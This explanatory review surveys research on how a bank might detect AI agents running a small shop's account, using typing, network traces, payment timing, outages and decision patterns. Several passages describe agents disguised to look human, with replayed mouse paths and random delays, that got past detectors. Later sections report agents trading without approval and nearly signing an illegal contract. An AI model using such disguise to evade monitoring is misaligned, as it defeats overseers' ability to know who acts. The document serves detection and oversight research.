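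Both features reflect Playwright, the browser-automation software that carried out Claude's instructions. A person using a mouse makes many small movements before each click, and their clicks vary in length. Playwright's clicks lack most of this movement and variation. In the paper's words, the detector identifies "automation pipelines" and not "agent cognition".

A fixed script that ran through Playwright would presumably leave the same traces as Claude did. The study doesn't show whether this is true, because the team generated its 5,000 bot sessions from statistical assumptions about how bots behave instead of recording real programs. The detector may therefore not separate agents from bots as well at a bank, where one customer's software follows the owner's fixed rules and another's makes its own choices.

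A detector could also have relied on differences between the tasks that people and agents did. The human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, while Claude filled in forms, read articles and logged in to accounts. The people used only a mouse, so a detector could have done well just by learning that sessions with typing came from agents. The team checked for this by removing every feature it thought was linked to the task, and agent detection stayed perfect.

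That check helps, but some of the difference may still come from the tasks rather than from who did them. Solving a visual puzzle probably takes more mouse movement than reading a page, and the rate of mouse movement was one of the two most important features. Choudhary and colleagues say that future work should compare people and agents on the same tasks. FP-Agent did this and also found that agents' pointers jumped, which makes the general finding more credible than the Munich data alone would.

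The study also shows that recall alone can be a misleading measure of a detector. Using just one feature, the model caught every agent, but only because it labeled every session as an agent. Its recall was 1.00, but its precision was 0.33 because only a third of the test sessions came from agents.

### Adding network traces

A website learns something about its visitors before they interact with the page. The browser and the site first agree on how to encrypt their connection, and the browser then sends requests with headers that include its name and preferred language. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested how much these network traces add to evidence from behaviour.

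The team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared six agents, three traditional crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) and 30 people. Each agent and crawler made 30 runs and each person made one, so every group had 30 sessions. The agents and people visited seven pages with small tasks, such as entering an email address or finding a button that appeared only when the mouse was over a panel. The table shows how well each type of signal identified the groups.

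| Type of signal | Average F1 | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Encryption set-up | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Request headers | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Network signals were available sooner than behavioural ones and were the most useful after the first few requests. Behavioural signals became more useful as the visitor did more on the page. With all signals combined, average F1 passed 0.6 after three requests. A bank could use an early warning from network signals to decide which sessions to watch more closely, but blocking anyone at that level of F1 would be rash.

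The classifier could not distinguish all the agents by their network signals, because Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical traces. It never correctly identified Gemini from its encryption set-up or its headers. The headers did show that all three used a "headless" browser, one that runs without a visible window. The kitchenware shop's agent works in the owner's ordinary browser, so its headers might not contain this sign.

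To protect their privacy, all 30 participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers. This helps explain the high scores for people, because a classifier could partly recognise them by recognising that laptop's connection. When the team removed the features most closely tied to a particular machine, F1 for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 for the encryption set-up and from 0.95 to 0.94 for headers.

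The design of the test may also have contributed to the perfect score for behaviour. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last task in all 30 runs, while the people had instructions to complete all seven pages. The behavioural features included which pages each visitor had opened, so the classifier could have identified some agents without considering how they typed. A bank would not have that clue, because its customers have no set list of pages to complete.

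### The same agent through different tools

FP-Agent and the Massachusetts study recorded different typing behavior for Claude and Skyvern, which matters to anyone building a list of known agents. In FP-Agent, Claude for Chrome usually filled in boxes without pressing a key. In the Massachusetts study, where the team ran Claude through a different tool, it pressed 40 to 70 keys per session and entered text one character at a time. Skyvern typed in FP-Agent but produced almost no key presses in the Massachusetts study.

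In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 AI models on Wikipedia and Amazon and tried to identify each model from its clicks, scrolls and timing. When every model used the same tool, F1 for the most recognisable model reached 0.96. A classifier trained on one tool and tested on another did little better than random guessing. Training on both tools restored average F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81.

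The classifier struggled to recognise a model as new if it had not been trained on it. It did somewhat better than chance for most such models, but for one it did worse than chance in three of the four sets of tasks. This matters because providers release new models every few months. The classifier also needed many events to identify even a known model. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred.

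This study is narrower than the other three because Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the website had already identified the visitor as an agent, and they included no human sessions. At most, a bank could use such a classifier to learn which model the shop uses.

### How long the signals last

These studies mainly tested agents in their ordinary settings. Some of the differences they found result from choices that developers made and can change. For example, Skyvern's code sets a 10 ms gap between keystrokes, close to the 9.5 ms that Wang and colleagues measured. They expect an arms race in which agents become more human-like and today's detection features lose their value.

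The Munich team tested its detector against agents that tried to look human. In 1,274 further sessions, the agents used increasingly realistic mouse paths and timing, up to replays of movements recorded from real people. The detector caught all of them. Copying the shape of human movements didn't help, because the automation software still delivered the clicks and scrolls in its own way. But all of these sessions used Playwright, and Choudhary and colleagues say that agents that control the computer in other ways would probably escape detection. Some commercial agents already work differently.

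Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added random delays between an agent's actions. A classifier trained on normal sessions did much worse on the delayed ones, but one retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of its performance by relying less on the timing of actions and more on the actions themselves. An operator can therefore keep a detector effective by retraining it, but only after noticing that the agents have changed and collecting labelled sessions from them. The researchers already knew about the change because they had made it themselves.

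Kang and colleagues left testing against adaptive agents to future work. In November 2026, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* reported that an agent built to look human got past most of the defences tested, although the intervals between its actions still differed from people's.

Deliberate disguise is a smaller worry for the kitchenware shop than for a bank's fraud team. The owner has nothing to hide and would probably leave the agent in its ordinary settings, where these detectors did best. An ordinary update is more likely to cause problems. If the agent's developer changed how it fills in forms, perhaps to make it work on more websites, the bank's detector could stop recognising it overnight.

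The bank could compare each new session with six months of the owner's own typing instead of with the typing of strangers, an advantage that none of these experiments used. A drop in the gap between keystrokes from about 120 ms to 5 ms would be easy to detect. But the comparison would also raise an alert if the owner broke a wrist, hired a part-time bookkeeper or started using a program that fills in forms automatically, so the bank would still have to find out what had caused the change.

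### When there is no page to watch

In these studies, a program running inside a web page records all the behaviour. An agent may not need the page. Many banks offer business customers a programming interface, through which software sends instructions straight to the bank's systems. To pay a supplier, the software sends a short message with the account number, the amount and a credential that proves it has permission. Nobody types, scrolls or moves a mouse, so there are no session signals to record.

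In an experiment, the Massachusetts crawlers fetched pages without running the JavaScript in them, so the team recorded no behaviour from their 90 sessions. Network traces still identified the crawlers almost perfectly, because each one connected in its own consistent way. A bank might similarly be able to recognise which program was connecting to its interface.

The bank would learn very little about control from detecting software on a programming interface, because every customer there uses it. On the website, software use is at least unusual enough to justify asking the customer about it.

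If the shop's agent moved from the website to the interface in month ten, the bank would see the typing stop and the payments continue. The bank could review every customer who showed this change, but many of them would only have bought accounting software.

### Who is typing and who decides

None of the experiments compared a closely supervised agent with an unsupervised one. FP-Agent's design nearly excluded supervision. To keep the sessions running, FP-Agent instructed agents in the flight task not to wait for permission before any step, and gave them permission in advance in the forum task. This was sensible for a study of software detection, but it removed the pauses in which an owner might have checked the work.

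The bank might learn little even from those pauses, because an owner usually approves an agent's action in the agent's own window, which the bank's page can't monitor. The bank would see only a delay before the payment, which a slow AI model can also cause. An owner who took over the mouse to correct an amount would leave better evidence of supervision, because human traces would appear in the middle of an agent's session. None of these studies tested whether a detector can find such mixed sessions.

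An invented example shows how far apart the two questions can be. Suppose a bank has 1,000 small shops as customers:

| Who operates the account | Who decides | Shops | Detector's result | Handover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owner | 780 | Human | No |
| Owner, copying the agent's instructions unchecked | Agent | 20 | Human | Yes |
| Agent | Owner, through effective approval or review | 140 | Software | No |
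| Agent | Agent | 60 | Software | Yes |

The detector identifies software perfectly, so its F1 for detecting software is 1. It flags 200 shops, but only 60 of them have had a handover, so its precision for detecting handovers is 30%. It also misses the 20 owners who type in whatever the agent tells them, so its recall is 75%. Its F1 for detecting handovers is therefore 0.43. Better measurements of typing could not improve that score, because the detector already classifies every session correctly as human or software.

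The 20 owners who copy an agent's instructions are the hardest to find. Xu and Malkin studied people who did much the same thing, letting a chatbot write their survey answers and then entering the answers themselves. Their main test, which looked for repeated copying and pasting, flagged 8% of participants on one recruitment platform. On another platform, where they also counted people who admitted using AI, the figure was 83.7%. Both figures are estimates, because they had no independent record of who had used a chatbot.

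The test would miss anyone who retyped the chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would bother, because retyping a paragraph saves no time. But a payment consists of only a name, an account number and an amount, which an owner could easily retype from the agent's window.

Typing rhythm might distinguish composing a text from copying one. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, used typing records from 4,971 writers. People tend to slow down where the text becomes more complex, and they do so much more when composing than when copying. Given one session of each kind, the method would tell them apart about 83% of the time. Condrey works for a company in this field. The result also comes from written texts, which provide many more keystrokes than a payment form does.

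Even a test that detected copying perfectly would be of little use to the shop's bank, because an owner copies the amount whether it comes from an invoice or from an agent's instructions. The owner copying from an invoice may have spent an hour deciding whether to pay it.

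## Detecting agents from the timing and size of payments

When an agent pays through a programming interface, there is no typing to analyze, but the bank still records the time and amount of every payment. People sleep, get interrupted and tend to choose round numbers, so their payments might look different from software's. Researchers have tested this mainly on public blockchains, where anyone can read every payment. In 2026, two studies applied the idea to the timing of activity on a forum for AI agents. None of these studies used bank accounts.

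### Five measures of a payment history

Suppose the card company deposits the kitchenware shop's takings as one sum each day, so nearly all of the shop's ten or so daily payments are outgoing.

The longest gap between payments is a rough proxy for sleep. If the owner makes one payment at 22:40 and the next at 08:10, the gap is nine and a half hours. An agent that spreads ten payments evenly over day and night never pauses for more than 2.4 hours. *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024) introduced a version of this measure that averages the longest gap in each two-day period, which reduces the effect of time zones.

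A bank can also measure how widely an account spreads its activity over the 24 hours. It sorts the payments by hour of the day and calculates the entropy, where p is the share of payments in each hour:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If every payment falls in the same hour, H is 0. An even spread over four evening hours gives 2, and an even spread over all 24 gives about 4.6, the maximum.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how regular the gaps between payments are. Four gaps of four hours each give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their standard deviation is 5.2 hours, so the coefficient is 1.3.

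If 12 of 40 payments are multiples of $10, the share of round amounts is 30%. The definition of "round" that Niedermayer and colleagues use allows up to seven significant digits. That suits Ethereum amounts, which can have many decimal places, but a bank would need its own definition because this one would make every payment below $100,000 round.

Finally, many natural collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which small first digits are more common than large ones. The expected share of amounts that start with the digit d is:

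P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of payment amounts should start with 1 and 4.6% with 9, or about 90 and 14 of every 300 payments. A statistical test measures how far an account departs from that pattern. A shop that buys a lot of postage at $4.20 would fail the test whether a person or an AI agent made the payments.

The two measures of amounts are of little use for the shop, because suppliers set most of the amounts. An invoice for $412.37 leads to a payment of $412.37 whether the owner or the agent pays it. The payer chooses the figure only in a few cases, such as an advertising budget or a goodwill refund, and AI models can have human-looking habits there too. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models recommended without searching the web were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected from an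 even spread. But in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models trained to follow instructions avoided round numbers when they simply had to pick a number. Whether an agent favours round amounts therefore seems to depend on the task. First digits may not expose an agent either, since the six models in *Benford's Curse* (2025) favoured small digits, much as their training text does.

### People and bots on Ethereum

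Ethereum is a public network on which people and programs hold wallets and send one another digital money. *Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network* (Zwang, Somin and colleagues, 2018), an early study, plotted the time between each wallet's transactions. Human activity usually produces a smooth curve, with many short gaps and few long ones. The Ethereum curve had spikes at exact intervals such as 24 hours. Many of these spikes came from mining pools, groups that share computing power and pay out the rewards to their members.

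Niedermayer and colleagues combined timing with many other clues. They took all 270 wallets that sent a transaction in two blocks (batches of transactions) in September 2022. Two people independently labelled each wallet as human or bot, using web records, graphs and summary statistics. A third person decided the 31 wallets on which they disagreed, which left 133 human and 137 bot wallets. The team then calculated 83 features from about two weeks of each wallet's history and used them to train classifiers.

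A random forest classified 83% of the wallets correctly. Its precision was 87% and its recall 77%, so it missed almost a quarter of the bots. The spread of outgoing transactions over the day influenced its decisions most. Two measures of how often the wallet sent transactions, along with the highest price it paid for processing, ranked second to fourth, and the longest gap ranked fifth. Round amounts and first digits were not in the top five. A bank could calculate the timing features but not the price feature, because its customers don't bid for faster processing as Ethereum users do.

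The 83% measures agreement with the labellers, who disagreed with each other on 11% of the wallets. If the labellers relied on timing when they studied the graphs, the classifier may partly have learned to copy their reasoning.

The definition of a bot is a bigger problem for detecting handovers. A wallet counts as a bot if software has sent at least one transaction from it "without human oversight". If a shop owner approved 299 payments a month but let software send the rent unchecked, the shop's wallet would count as a bot, although the owner would still be running the shop. The study also covers conventional software, such as trading programs and cryptocurrency exchanges' wallets, rather than AI agents. Half of the wallets in the study were bots, but handovers are probably rare, so if a bank used the same classifier, most of the accounts it flagged could be false positives.

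Later wallet studies are larger but still concern conventional bots. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics*, used Ethereum data up to May 2022 to sort 15,813 wallets into people, trading bots and "Sybil" bots, which pose as many separate people to collect rewards. Their best model was right 87% of the time, but timing contributed little. The entropy of the gaps between transactions was 3.33 for people and 3.17 for both kinds of bot. Scrambling the timing also reduced one model's performance less than scrambling the order of the transactions. Sybil bots were the hardest to find, and no model found more than 59% of them.

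On Solana, another blockchain, *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025) reports better results from features that included the average gap between transactions and how much that gap varied. The researchers checked 194 of their classifier's decisions, and 188 were right. The classifier mistook three people who traded very often in a single day for bots, and three bots that traded slowly but steadily for people. A shop owner who pays a month of invoices in one evening might also be mistaken for a bot. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) adds fees, success rates and the range of assets to such features, but it still studies trading programs.

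### When the normal customer is software

AI agents pay for things on blockchains. A protocol called x402 lets a program buy data or computing from a website as it requests it, usually with a digital dollar called USDC. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days, worth $639,049, or about five cents each. However, these payments don't give researchers a clean sample of agent activity, because an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

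Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments over 280 days to separate real purchases from payments that operators made among their own wallets. Most of the usual warning signs failed. High volume and regular timing no longer distinguish fake purchases, because real buyers are programs too. For example, a program that buys data at a fixed $0.001 per request can legitimately send identical round amounts all day.

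One timing measure still helped. It captures how strongly a payer's activity rises and falls over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. Among payers with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.79 for payers of publicly advertised services, 0.12 for payers in clusters of linked wallets, and 0.08 for payers whose money provably never left the operator's wallets. A random payer from the first group would score higher than a random payer from the last about 85% of the time.

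The daily rhythm probably comes from people whose requests trigger the payments, so a program can follow a human day while making every payment itself. Conversely, a service with users in many time zones may be busy around the clock even though each user sleeps. In either case, the rhythm reflects demand for the service, not who supervises the software. Ling and colleagues observe that "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment".

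### Li's study of Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents write posts instead of making payments, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used it to study which agents acted alone and which had a person telling them what to do. That question is closer to detecting a handover than anything in the wallet studies.

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at set intervals to read the forum and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly and that human intervention would make the timing less regular. To test this, Li measured the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each account's posts. Li excluded accounts with fewer than five posts, as well as all comments, because agents often write comments in reaction to others.

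That left 9,838 of 55,932 accounts. Li labelled the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

Nobody had a record of which agents people had prompted, so Li compared the timing labels with other evidence. Signs in the content, such as promotional language, had almost no association with the labels, and neither did details of the owners' Twitter accounts. Both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li interprets this as evidence that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the timing labels did not measure human involvement at all.

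The main evidence for the timing labels comes from a shutdown of about 44 hours after a security breach. Moltbook cancelled every agent's login, and people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, which would support the labels.

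The comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper doesn't explain why it uses a baseline of 36.9% when 54.8% of the classified accounts were irregular. The lower figure may come from an earlier analysis, since Li says preliminary work found less human influence. With 54.8% as the baseline, irregular accounts were 1.6 times as common among the early returners as among all classified accounts, instead of 2.4 times.

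The shutdown may also have made some regular accounts look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours and has 20 gaps between posts, one of them the 44-hour shutdown. The average gap is then six hours and the standard deviation about 8.7 hours, which gives a coefficient of about 1.5. The agent therefore counts as human-influenced even though it kept to its schedule whenever the forum was open. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention any correction for the shutdown. Every account that posted both before and after the shutdown would have this long gap in its history, which could explain part of the 87.7%.

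The paper's methods section also gives start and end times about 68 hours apart, although the introduction's start date of 1 February would fit a gap of 44 hours. The paper reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart and attributes this to scheduled agents coming back before the humans did, which contradicts its main conclusion. Li acknowledges that the work took less than three weeks and may contain errors.

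Even without other flaws, this experiment would partly measure how soon owners noticed the problem, because a person had to reconnect each agent. An account with an attentive owner could have returned quickly even if its agent was perfectly regular.

### Irregular but automated

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, April 2026) analyzed 40 days of combined posts and comments from the 100 most active Moltbook accounts that were still running at the end of that period. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, which the paper defined as a coefficient of 0.7 or more, yet 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person.

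The findings conflict partly because the papers used different data. Li left out comments, which Zerhoudi and colleagues included, and covered thousands of ordinary accounts instead of the 100 busiest. One paper also describes checks at least four hours apart, while the other describes checks every 30 minutes. Moltbook changed its instructions to agents several times in those weeks, so both descriptions may have been right at different times.

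The larger disagreement is about what irregular timing means. An agent started by a timer acts at regular intervals, but one that responds to people or other programs acts when their requests arrive. If those requests arrive independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of the gaps between them equals the mean gap. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then exactly 1 in theory and close to 1 in a long record.

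Zerhoudi and colleagues used this to model agents that read a stream of posts and decided separately whether to answer each one. The real gaps between actions were more uneven than the model predicted, with bursts of very fast actions followed by long pauses. They attribute this to programs that process work in batches, which pushes the coefficient above 1.

A low coefficient is therefore reasonable evidence of a timer, but a high one is not evidence that a person is in control. A likely example in Li's data is a group of 118 posts with identical text, all from accounts with very irregular timing, which the timing rule labels as human-influenced. A person may well have started that campaign, but a script could easily have sent the posts.

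### The same calculation for the shop

The table applies these ideas to the kitchenware shop, with ten payments a day in every case. The labels use Li's cut-offs.

| Who pays, and when | Coefficient of variation | Longest gap in two days | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a timer, every 2.4 hours | 0 | 2.4 hours | Autonomous |
| Agent answering customers who write at random, day and night | 1.0 | About 8 hours | On the boundary |
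| Agent answering customers who write at random but sleep for eight hours | 1.4 | About 11 hours | Human-influenced |
| Agent paying ten invoices in one daily batch | 3.0 | 24 hours | Human-influenced |
| Owner paying ten invoices in one sitting each evening | 3.0 | 23.7 hours | Human-influenced |

When customers write at random around the clock, the agent's refunds and postage payments are on average 2.4 hours apart, with a standard deviation of 2.4 hours. If the customers all sleep at the same time, the average stays the same, but about one gap in ten includes a night, which raises the standard deviation to 3.3 hours and the coefficient of variation to 1.4. If the owner instead makes the payments in one sitting each evening, with nine gaps of two minutes and one of 23 hours 42 minutes, the average is still 2.4 hours but the standard deviation is 7.1 hours.

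Only the timer stands out, and accounting software that sends payments on a schedule would produce the same result even if the owner checked each payment. The agent that answers customers at all hours has a longest gap between payments that looks like a night's sleep, but only because the shop makes so few payments. On an account with 1,000 payments a day, an eight-hour gap would be much better evidence that a person was asleep.

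A bank could distinguish the last two rows by measuring the time between payments in the batch. The owner might leave two minutes between payments, while an agent needs only a second or two. But this would again detect software rather than a handover, because ten payments that the owner carefully approved could also leave the account within seconds of one another.

Comparing the shop's payments with its own earlier ones would help more, as it does with typing. A bank that saw the longest gap between payments shrink from eleven hours to three in month seven would have good reason to ask what had changed. But if the new agent worked in daily batches, its payments could have almost the same coefficient as the owner's evening payments did.

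### Would an outage expose an agent?

Moltbook's shutdown suggests a different test, checking whether an account becomes inactive when an AI company's service fails. Many agents depend on an AI model that runs on another company's servers, so an account that becomes inactive during an outage may depend on that service. There appears to be no published trial of this test on bank accounts, so any estimate of how well it would work has to rely on related evidence.

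Anthropic's Claude was disrupted from 14:23 to 16:27 UTC on 29 September 2026, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026). Jones's *Claude Outage Disrupts AI Services, Raises Crypto Concerns* (2026) reports that the disruption affected both the chat app and the programming interface that agents use. An agent built on Claude could therefore have stopped working.

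The shop's bank would learn very little from that one outage. At ten payments a day, spread at random, the shop would average 0.86 payments in those two hours, and on 42% of ordinary days it would make none. The chance of it making no payments in any of five such outages is only about 1.4%, but in a bank with 10,000 similar accounts, about 135 would fit that pattern by luck. An owner who pays bills only in the evening would never make a payment during an afternoon outage, so the bank would also have to compare each outage with the same hours on normal days.

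The bank could need a long time to observe enough outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a study of investors, found 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The bank would also have to guess which company's model each customer used, and an agent that could switch to a second company's model might not stop during an outage.

People who only consult AI can also stop transacting when it goes down. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. Stock trading volume fell significantly during the outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). A shop owner who asks a chatbot to check each invoice might likewise wait for it to come back before paying, without ever having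 handed over control of the payments.

Continued activity during an outage would not rule out an agent either. *AIDA* (2026) compares a registry of 709 AI service disruptions with activity on Ethereum. During OpenAI outages, the number of new trading programs that people or agents released fell to 68% of its usual level, with a margin of error from 48% to 94%. Trading by arbitrage bots, which exploit price differences, stayed at 99% of its usual level during outages across all the AI companies. This is probably because developers use AI to write these programs, which can then run without it. The shop's agent could write a simple script that would keep paying regular suppliers while the agent was offline.

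A burst of late payments after the service returned might be a better clue than a pause in payments during the outage. In *AIDA*, releases of new trading programs rose to about twice their usual level in a recovery period as long as the outage. NoCrash describes businesses that discover an outage hours later, when they find a backlog of failed tasks. But the owner who waited for a chatbot would also catch up afterwards. A wider internet failure could produce the same pattern if it took down the shop's website along with the AI service, because orders would stop and then resume.

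The test would probably work better across a bank's business customers than for a single shop. If payments from 10,000 small businesses were 5% lower during every OpenAI outage than in the same hours of other weeks, the bank could estimate how much of its customers' activity relied on OpenAI. It still could not tell which of those customers had stopped supervising their agents.

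## Detecting agents from their choices and their writing

An agent running a shop may pay at the owner's usual hours but still buy different goods, reorder sooner, refund more readily or answer complaints in another tone. A bank could therefore check whether the account's decisions still resemble the owner's past ones. Research on chess shows that a person can be identified from their decisions alone, given enough of them. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on shops, and experiments with AI-run businesses suggest that agents' habits can change with each new model.

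### Predicting the owner's next choice

The bank would first model the owner's past choices: which suppliers the shop orders from, how much stock it buys at once, how often it refunds customers who complain, and how much it risks on a new product. It would then measure how accurately the model predicts new choices.

Suppose the owner has placed 80% of orders with supplier A, 15% with B and 5% with C. A standard measure of surprise, in bits, uses the probability p that the model gave to the shop's actual choice:

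surprise = −log₂ p

An order from A scores 0.3, one from B scores 2.7 and one from C scores 4.3. While the owner keeps to these habits, the average is about 0.9. If an agent splits the orders 50%, 30% and 20%, the average rises to about 1.8.

The average also varies by chance, so the bank needs enough orders to tell whether an agent caused the change. In this example, 13 orders would typically put the agent's average about three standard errors above the owner's, which would rarely happen by chance. An agent that raised the average by only 0.2 bits would take about 300 orders to detect.

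The bank also sees little of each decision. It knows that the shop paid supplier B $412.37, but not what A would have charged or whether A had run out of stock. The company that hosts the online shop would have better data, including prices, complaints and replies.

### Recognising chess players by their moves

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 63.7 million online chess games by 16,181 players. The network turns each game into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists from the same player's games similar. To identify an unknown player, the method averages the lists from 100 of that player's games and finds the closest match among the candidates, each represented by 100 known games.

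| Moves used | Candidates | Correct player found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole games | 2,844 | 98% |
| From move 15 | 2,844 | 86% |
| From move 15, including less active players | 41,184 | 54% |
| From move 15, top-ranked players | 2,157 | 31% |

A random guess among 2,844 players would be right 0.04% of the time, so even the lower figures are impressive.

Much of what identifies a player is in the openings, which players memorise and repeat. A far simpler model that compared only five opening moves identified the right player 93% of the time. The kitchenware shop's regular suppliers and usual order sizes are like these openings. An agent could copy them from the shop's records, so the habits that best identify the owner may also be the easiest for an agent to keep.

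Mistakes are harder to copy. An earlier study, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), identified 98.3% of 400 players from all their moves in 100 games, and 98.9% from only the moves that reduced their winning chances by more than 10%. An owner who orders too many cake tins every November may likewise be easier to recognise from that habit than from restocking the best-selling pan, which almost any owner or agent would do.

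A person's style also depends on the situation. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split one player's chess games as White by two common first moves, and the two groups differed about as much as games by different players. An owner who switched from selling pans to selling garden furniture might also look like a different person.

In the chess task, the right player was always among the candidates, so the network only had to pick the closest match. A bank knows the account's owner but not who might replace them, so it has to decide how much the account's behavior must change before it suspects a replacement. The chess results don't include a false positive rate for that decision or any accounts that passed from a person to an AI.

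### Why a shop gives less evidence

If a chess player makes 20 moves per game after the opening, 100 games contain 2,000 decisions, each with a complete record of the position. The shop makes about 300 payments a month, but customers' orders determine most of its postage. If 40 payments a month reflect a real choice, the shop would need more than four years to record 2,000 choices. The owner's six months in charge would provide 240, about as many as 12 chess games.

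Accuracy falls quickly at that scale. The study of 400 players identified only 11% of them from the later moves of ten games. The newer network needs less data, and its accuracy levels off at around 50 games. Checking one owner is also easier than searching through hundreds of players, so the 11% figure doesn't predict how accurate the bank's check would be.

However, 240 payments may reflect far fewer decisions. If the owner switches from supplier A to supplier C, the next 13 orders may all go to C. The surprise score would count them as 13 unusual choices and raise an alert, although the owner made only one decision.

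### How agents buy and bargain

A bank could detect AI agents without modelling each owner if the agents had habits that people lack. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Some AI agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and others acted for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

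The buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Longer lists led to worse purchases, and the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of results rose from three to 100.

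The experiment had no human buyers, so it doesn't show that the habit is unique to AI. Plenty of busy shop owners also take the first acceptable quote. The experiment also used 2025 models, and it seems no one has published a repeat with models from late 2026.

A product's position on a page also affects agents' choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents favoured products in the top row, though their preferred columns differed by model. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect. In *Magentic Marketplace*, by contrast, the leading models showed little preference for any place in the search results. People have position biases too. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites research in which human shoppers looked more often at the centre of a display and at the middle shelves. An observer could use position to help identify an agent only if they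 had the page as the agent saw it, which a bank does not have.

Bargaining might leave a clearer trace in payments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed 69 employees and traded their belongings without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial markets, the stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12.

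Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices those employees had set, the instruction made no statistically significant difference to sale prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The shop's prices after a handover might therefore depend more on the model than on whether the owner is a tough negotiator. The evidence is weak, since the traders all worked for one company and there was no comparison group of people bargaining for themselves.

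One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A person would be unlikely to do that, but the user's bank would have seen only an ordinary purchase.

### Businesses that AI has run

Longer experiments give a better idea of what an agent does after months in charge. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small office shop. At first the agent lost money. It offered a 25% staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, said it would end discounts, and resumed them within days.

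In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added an AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents were ready to make a contract fixing the future price of onions, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

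Andon Labs, which built the office shop with Anthropic, has since opened larger businesses with real premises. At its San Francisco store, Andon Market, an AI manager called Luna chooses the products and prices. Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that another agent, at the company's Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

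Someone who knew the business might notice such mistakes. But the café's bank would see only a payment to a food wholesaler, which is normal for a café.

Forgetting is another recurring problem. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). At the kitchenware shop, a forgetful agent might refund one customer and refuse the next with the same complaint, although a tired owner could do the same.

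KPMG and the University of Amsterdam began their "zero-person company", a webshop selling personalised AI art, with five AI agents in executive roles. KPMG (2025) reports that the agents drifted off task, ignored instructions or stopped working. The researchers then divided the work into small tasks and gave each one to a temporary agent. This arrangement produced more consistent results. A business organised this way might have no single decision style to recognise.

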